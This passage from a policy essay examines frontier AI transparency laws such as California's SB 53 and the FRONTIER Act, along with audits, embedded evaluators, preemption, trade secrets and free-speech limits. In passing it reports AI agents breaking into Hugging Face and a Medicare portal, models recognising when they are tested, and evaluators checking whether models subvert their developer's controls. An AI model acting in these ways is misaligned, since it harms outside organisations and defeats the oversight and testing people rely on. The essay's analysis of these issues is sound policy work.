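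OpenAI denied this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and it believed the model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI admitted that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

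The Midas Project isn't neutral. During OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed it and another advocacy group. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. But the complaint is based on public documents, so anyone can assess it without trusting the group.

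The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there has been no public ruling on the complaint. California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta said 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His remarks don't settle the argument about the framework's wording.

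The dispute shows that publishing a framework lets outsiders catch a possible breach within days. It also shows that vague wording benefits a company, which can choose the most favorable reading after the release.

### Restaurants, surgeons and chemical plants

In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, usually an A, B or C, near the entrance. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was probably the best-known evidence that disclosure works.

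*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, reanalysed the health data and found that the fall in illness couldn't be credited to the grades. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before grading began, so hospital admissions would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading showed the same fall. The higher inspection scores are weaker evidence, because an inspector may hesitate to give 89 points when 90 earns an A.

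Researchers could easily make the same mistake about transparency rules for AI. If a law passes soon after a bad run of incidents, the next year will probably look better whether or not the law helps. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, researchers would also have few similar companies outside SB 53 to compare with those it covers.

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania started publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to a 1994 study by Edward Hannan and colleagues. But surgeons can also lower their death rates by turning away patients who are likely to die, particularly if the official adjustment leaves out a risk they can see. In a 1996 survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of Pennsylvania heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the sickest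 patients.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues looked for this effect in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated, because looking only at surgery patients would have hidden the effect. Report cards helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but they also led surgeons to operate on healthier people. Overall, costs rose and outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

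A developer that had to publish its failure rate on difficult tasks could similarly lower the rate without improving its model. It could make the model refuse more requests from people in distress, or give its agents only supervised work in the month it measured. To catch this, a rule would have to require developers to count everyone who asked for help, including those the model refused.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory after the Bhopal disaster. Plants' reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these reports with readings from government air monitors, which didn't always show reductions as large as the plants had claimed.

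De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many collections of numbers that span a wide range, the digit d comes first with a frequency of

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This pattern is known as Benford's law. People who make numbers up tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The plants' figures for lead and nitric acid didn't fit the expected pattern. That isn't proof of lying, because the law allows plants to estimate their releases, and rounding can also distort the digits.

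Regulators could at least check the plants' reports against measurements of the air outside. Nobody outside an AI company has a similar way to check what it reports about its internal agents. The closest substitute is the records of an organisation that the agents have attacked, which exist only after something has gone badly wrong.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies and found that disclosure works best when it fits into decisions people already make. Readers have to get the information when they need it, understand it and act on it. The company then has to notice their reaction and find it worthwhile to improve.

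Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. A risk report can run to nearly 200 pages, compared with the single letter of a hygiene grade, and few people will read it before using a chatbot. Business customers are more likely to have someone who can read it. Customers can switch to another developer fairly easily, and companies in such a competitive market would quickly notice if they did.

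The bigger problem is that customers may have no reason to switch. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may never have used the developer's products, and the customer might even prefer an agent that gets around obstacles. For disclosures about catastrophic risk and misalignment, the readers who matter are therefore officials, insurers and legislators, who can put pressure on developers when customers won't. Customers are more likely to act on data about mental health and child safety, because a parent choosing between two chatbots has a direct reason to care which one alerts families sooner.

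The last condition is that making real improvements must be easier than making the reported numbers look better. Surgeons could choose their patients, and a developer can choose its tests, its definitions and how much it monitors. A disclosure rule that leaves all these choices to the company may improve its numbers more than its practices.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails because people facing an unfamiliar decision don't want to study it, often can't understand the documents, and receive far too many of them. Legislators keep adding disclosures because they cost the government little and offend few people, and a disclosure can take the place of a rule that would protect the public. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops in *Does Anyone Read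 the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement.

This is a strong argument against expecting ordinary users to read system cards, but a weaker one against publishing data for specialists, since a few people can read a document for everyone else. The Midas Project needed only a handful of readers to make its complaint. But those readers need some way to make the company respond, and a complaint that gets no public answer gives other companies little reason to change.

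### Self-assessment and audits

The simplest way to judge a company is to have it assess itself, as Anthropic does in its 2026 Public Benefit Report. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires such companies to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well they have served that purpose. Their directors set the objectives and choose the standards for measuring progress. Unless their own rules say otherwise, these companies don't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

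*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers' reports on their own internal models can contain accurate and useful facts. It acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because the reports leave a written record, and a false one could later embarrass the company. That reasoning depends on the truth coming out, which may not happen when a model never leaves the company.

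An independent auditor, such as the one Illinois will require from 2028, can compare a company's promises with its records. Suppose a company's log contains 1,000 incidents and staff have understated the severity of 50. An auditor who rereads 50 entries at random has about a 93% chance of finding at least one understated case. If staff understated only ten, the chance is about 40%. Rereading the log can't reveal an incident that staff never recorded, however large the sample. Audits are therefore good at catching careless or inconsistent reporting, but much worse at catching incidents that a company failed to notice or chose not to record.

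Researchers can also test a company's public products without an invitation and find faults that the company's own tests missed, but the company may ban or sue them. Chayes and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours to protect these researchers. Outside testers can't see internal models or logs, so they are most useful for checking claims about released products.

### Evaluators inside the companies

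An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to its staff, documents and internal systems. Nuclear power plants, banks and meat producers already have inspectors on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need this access to judge risks that depend on how a developer uses and controls its own models.

The first trial suggests they are right. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second trial, METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, was harder. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure directly. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

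In September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But in negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

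On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

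| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; can publish without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Six staff for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
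| METR at OpenAI | Misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitors | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Six weeks on site; findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied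 that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no industry standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits essential to the deal. Without that explanation, readers could mistake the results of a narrow investigation for evidence that nothing is wrong.

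Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another weakness. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a route for taking serious concerns to the company's board and eventually to the government. OpenAI's first assessments with Apollo and Transluce last weeks or months. No law requires these arrangements, so either developer could decide not to renew them.

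Embedded evaluators could detect a badly designed monitor, a misleading test or a gap between a policy and what staff do. They are less able to check data on how the public uses AI. Anthropic doesn't let METR see customer data, so METR couldn't verify published figures on suicidal users or on tasks businesses have automated. Checking such figures would require a different evaluator working under strict privacy rules.

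### Penalties and whistleblowers

Penalties can make a company more careful about what it publishes, though they don't detect false reports. They deter lying only if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. If a false report carries a fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, and the company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $100,000. If an honest report reduced one month's sales by 1%, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose about $17 million, so the fine would be too small even if the company were certain to be caught.

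The risk of losing customers or being sued may be a stronger deterrent to lying, and a publicly traded company could also face much heavier penalties for misleading investors. These risks apply mostly to lies that investors or customers care about, so they may do little to protect the accuracy of a statistic about lonely teenagers.

Employees can reveal things that were never logged, such as a manager's instruction to drop a worrying test. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators were also important, so no single method would have been enough.

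Dyck and his co-authors also found that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers, and such cases are common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards weren't generally available. SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation but offers no reward. An AI researcher who speaks up could still lose friends, future jobs and perhaps the chance to own valuable shares. Employees also can't report a failure that nobody at the company has noticed, and at first nobody at OpenAI noticed its breach of the Medicare portal.

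## What do developers and policymakers object to, and what are the replies?

Some opponents think transparency rules will ruin small companies, while others think the rules are too lenient on the largest developers. Developers also object to the cost, the loss of secrets, the number of different state laws and being forced by the government to speak at all.

### Rules that suit the big companies

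David Sacks attacked Clark's speech in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Clark replied that working with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation and that the company favoured a federal standard. A week later Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

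Regulation can help big companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors. The market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share. But the GDPR applies to companies of every size, while the frontier AI laws put most of their duties on a few large ones.

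The choice of threshold matters a lot. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, counts spending on AI as well as revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a developer is "large" if it has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, measured over three years. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The table applies both laws to three invented companies, each of which has trained a frontier model and had all its revenue and AI spending last year.

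| Revenue | AI spending | Large in California? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
| $600 million | $200 million | Yes | No |
| $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Yes, "very large" |

The federal version covers the rich start-up that California's version mostly misses, and exempts a company that earns a lot but spends little on AI. Neither burdens a new company with little money, but a threshold based on computing power alone eventually would. If the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $17 million in five years. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies, but it also means officials couldn't lower the thresholds to cover a dangerous model that took less computing power to train.

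Most of the largest developers opposed disclosure rules for at least two years, which would be surprising if the rules mainly protected them. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener that SB 1047 could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle frontier safety. But Anthropic told Governor Newsom the same month that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Wharton's *SB 53* describes the companies' reactions to the milder law that followed.

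| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favoured it | Endorsed it | Wants compulsory testing and a government power to block releases |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Saw some good in it but didn't endorse it | Asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 |
| Google | Opposed it | Wanted Congress to block state AI laws | Signed the voluntary White House accord |
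| Meta | Opposed it, partly to protect open models | Saw some good in it, but wanted Congress to block state AI laws | Signed the voluntary White House accord |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI start-ups | Opposed it | Called it an excessive burden | Accepted federal disclosure of basic facts about models in a December 2025 roadmap |

OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Google and Meta have moved less, since they have signed an unenforceable accord but have not supported a law.

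This history counts against a simple version of Sacks's charge but doesn't refute it. A company can oppose all rules at first, then support the version that hurts its rivals most once some rule looks inevitable. Duties to publish data on real use are the most likely to hurt rivals in this way. A developer that runs its own chatbot has records of how people use it, while one that releases open-weight models for others to run has almost none. If a law required the same figures from both, the open-weight developer could comply only by not releasing its weights. Legislators can avoid this by limiting the duty to records a company already holds, though they would then learn less about how open models are used.

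Economists sometimes test for this kind of harm by looking for companies that stay just below a threshold. In France, where extra labour rules begin at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many firms with exactly 49. There are too few frontier developers for this test to work here. Sacks's case would be much stronger if a start-up could show that it had dropped plans for a frontier model because of SB 53.

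### Fifty state laws or one federal law

Companies that operate nationwide would rather follow one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argued for this at a panel on 1 December. He cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also warned that smaller businesses would bear the heaviest costs and might withdraw from some states.

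The three frontier AI laws don't yet conflict like that, because a developer can mostly write one set of documents for all of them. Rules on deployment data could cause more trouble. If California counted late-night chatbot use for under-18s and New York counted it for under-16s, companies would do the work twice and parents couldn't compare the results. A national definition would help the people reading the figures as well as the companies producing them, so the need for one is a better argument for federal law than the burden of paperwork.

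The federal government has tried several times to override (or "preempt") state AI laws, but Congress hasn't passed a law to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted by existing federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

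Political pressure has worked better than law so far. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that children could foreseeably reach. Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring the bill back.

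Roll Call (2026) reported that in June Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues published a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the override. The FRONTIER Act, which the same six members introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. The bill would preserve state laws that protect minors. States could probably also still demand figures on jobs, since those have little to do with catastrophic risk.

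Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but it is stricter in several respects than the rules it would replace. Its summary lists loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights as reportable incidents, with no mention of death or injury as a condition. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted further improvements.

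States that gave up their own laws for this federal one could no longer correct Congress's mistakes. Weak federal rules on cigarette labels caused that problem in the 1960s. At the December panel, Fiefia said of the proposed freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would set a federal minimum standard and let more protective state laws stand. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without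 him.

With a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require a brief report within 72 hours, while federal law requires a detailed one within 15 days. A company could still face the current patchwork, plus lawsuits over which parts of it still apply. None of the three speakers at the December panel confidently predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year, and President Trump could veto one. In the meantime, developers could settle much of the argument about the burden by publishing how many hours they spend on documents for each state.

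### Secrets and safeguards

Disclosure can reveal training methods that may be worth billions of dollars, and it can help people get past a model's defences. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has taken the first objection furthest by suing to block AB 2013, California's law on training data. It argues that publishing even a summary would destroy trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which stops the government from taking private property without compensation.

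AB 2013 requires developers to disclose more revealing information than SB 53 does. They must name the sources or owners of their datasets, give the approximate number of data points, say whether they bought or licensed the data, and explain how they cleaned it. A competitor could use this to work out which data was worth buying. AB 2013 also has no exemption for trade secrets.

The court refused to suspend the law in March 2026. It accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to separate them from common knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A company can usually show a judge the details under seal, so it can defend a secret without making it public. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB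 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming ownership of facts about personal data and copyrighted work that came from other people.

The frontier safety laws deal with this problem by allowing redactions, and the FRONTIER Act would add "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds. That exception could let companies redact much of a transparency report, because the report is largely meant to explain how a company prevents risks.

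None of the three state laws gives ordinary readers a special way to challenge a redaction. An attorney general could sue over an unlawful redaction, but would first need a reason to suspect it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to hire a government-licensed verifier who could see unredacted material at any time. The federal Freedom of Information Act offers a better model for readers. Someone who requests a document can sue if an agency withholds part of it. The agency normally has to list what it withheld and why, and a judge can read the withheld text in private.

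Delaying publication is often enough to protect security. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. AI developers could similarly wait to publish details of a weakness in a safeguard until they have had time to fix it, though some weaknesses take longer to fix and developers cannot take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An independent reviewer could check whether companies redact too much by reading a random sample of the redacted passages each year and publishing the share of redactions that were justified.

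### Free speech

When an American government makes a company publish something, it regulates the company's speech, so the First Amendment applies. The result of a legal challenge often depends on which of three tests the judge chooses, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

- Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive it.
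- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", which must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

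Companies have recently persuaded courts to apply the harder tests. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Musk's social media company challenged a California law that required platforms to report regularly on how they moderated content. The lower court used *Zauderer* and let the law stand. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. The reports had to cover subjects such as hate speech, racism and misinformation, which the judges considered politically fraught. California settled in February 2025 and gave up the reporting requirement.

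The same court also blocked a rule requiring online services to report on risks to children and their plans to reduce them, because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content. Businesses would have submitted these reports to the state in confidence, so confidentiality doesn't necessarily protect a reporting law from being blocked.

xAI relied on this line of cases, and Judge Jesus Bernal partly agreed with it. He treated AB 2013 as a rule about commercial speech, since facts about training data help customers compare models, but he chose *Central Hudson* over the easier test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the main passages of his ruling. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. He was also unimpressed by xAI's complaint that the law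 doesn't define "dataset", a word that xAI had used with ease throughout its own complaint.

California has won only a preliminary ruling. To suspend the law, xAI had to show that it would probably win, and the judge found only a "distinct possibility" that it would. A fuller record might show that summaries of datasets are of little use to customers, or that California asked for more than it needed. xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year. Also in July, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting the state. The institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products, as summarised in its *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*.

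Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, rather than judgements, about a product that people use. The number of teenagers who had an account last month would fit that advice. A count of users with "emotional dependence" is riskier, because a company could argue that experts disagree about what the term means. Courts have struck down required warnings about possible causes of cancer because the science was in dispute.

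SB 53 requires developers to provide their own assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve more judgment than a list of datasets. But developers choose their own thresholds and wording, so they don't have to endorse the state's opinion. This may help the law survive in court.

### Costs and benefits

There are few good estimates of what transparency rules would cost developers. The largest figure in the debate comes from CCIA, whose chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it doesn't measure what any company would spend on a safety framework or an incident report.

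The Commerce Department made a more relevant estimate in September 2024, when it proposed that developers file quarterly reports on their largest training runs and safety tests. It expected the reports to take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. The department never put the rule into effect, and the estimate left out audits and public documents.

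The table compares one company's revenue with three possible annual costs. The first is the whole $1 million, assuming a single developer bears it. The second is the $4 million that companies reported spending in their first year under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rule on internal controls. The third is the cost of a hypothetical, deliberately expensive regime with 50 staff at $500,000 each and a $10 million audit.

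| Annual cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| $4 million | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| $35 million | 7% | 0.2% |

Even the expensive regime would cost the largest developers very little, but 7% of revenue would be a serious burden for a company that has just reached California's threshold. Legislators who want detailed data or frequent audits should therefore phase the duties in as companies grow.

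Besides costing money, a disclosure rule can waste the time of the safety researchers it depends on. Amodei, who supports these laws, says that a fixed list of safety requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on ones that hardly matter, while unexpected risks go unaddressed. He says Anthropic has seen this repeatedly with its own voluntary policies, which are easier to change than a statute.

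The benefits are even harder to estimate. Suppose the rules cost the whole industry $100 million a year. If the worst plausible accident would do $1 billion of damage, California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, the rules would have to cut the yearly chance of such an accident by ten percentage points to pay for themselves. If it would do $5 trillion of damage, as Ball imagines, a cut of 0.002 percentage points would be enough. Disputes over whether these laws are worth their cost therefore often depend on how dangerous each side thinks AI is.

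Data on everyday harms could be worth the work of collecting and publishing it even if it never prevented a catastrophe. If regular figures on users' distress led a company to withdraw a harmful version of its chatbot a month earlier, officials could estimate how many people had benefited. To weigh that benefit against the work, they would need records of how many hours developers spent on disclosure and which decisions the figures changed.

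### Disclosure instead of safeguards

In August 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model, test it, hire outside auditors and be able to shut it down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. According to Wharton, penalties could have reached 30% of the cost of the computing power. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept a form of the safety protocol and the incident reports, but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the limit on releases.

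Critics who wanted those duties argue that a transparency law can do harm by letting legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. Under such a law, a company that reports a serious danger can still release the model.

Amodei now accepts much of this. In his June 2026 essay, he writes that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Disclosure was meant to provide evidence for better laws, and he says it "felt like all that was possible" at the time. Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws persuaded him that the risks had arrived. He now wants the government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

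Such a power would make the capture charge more serious, because a company that can't pass an official test can't sell its model at all. Officials could also use the power to favour their friends. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and the FRONTIER Act has some. An emergency order could suspend a model only if the Secretary of Commerce made a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders wouldn't need that finding, but they would expire after 45 days. Final orders would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court.

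Another weakness of compulsory testing is that models such as GPT-6 Astra often recognise when they are being tested, so a regulator would have trouble setting a meaningful pass mark. The regulator would also need data on how approved models behaved in real use to learn whether its tests had predicted that behaviour, so compulsory testing, though it goes further than disclosure, would also depend on it.

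Disclosure laws haven't prevented stronger proposals so far. Within about a year of SB 53's signing, Illinois had added an audit requirement, and the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether it follows its own framework. But some of the pressure for stricter rules came from break-ins that the disclosure laws didn't reveal. A better test will come if California's legislators take up the emergency shutdown power that Newsom recommended in November. If developers that now praise SB 53 argue that disclosure makes such a power unnecessary, the critics will have been right that disclosure laws delay stronger rules.
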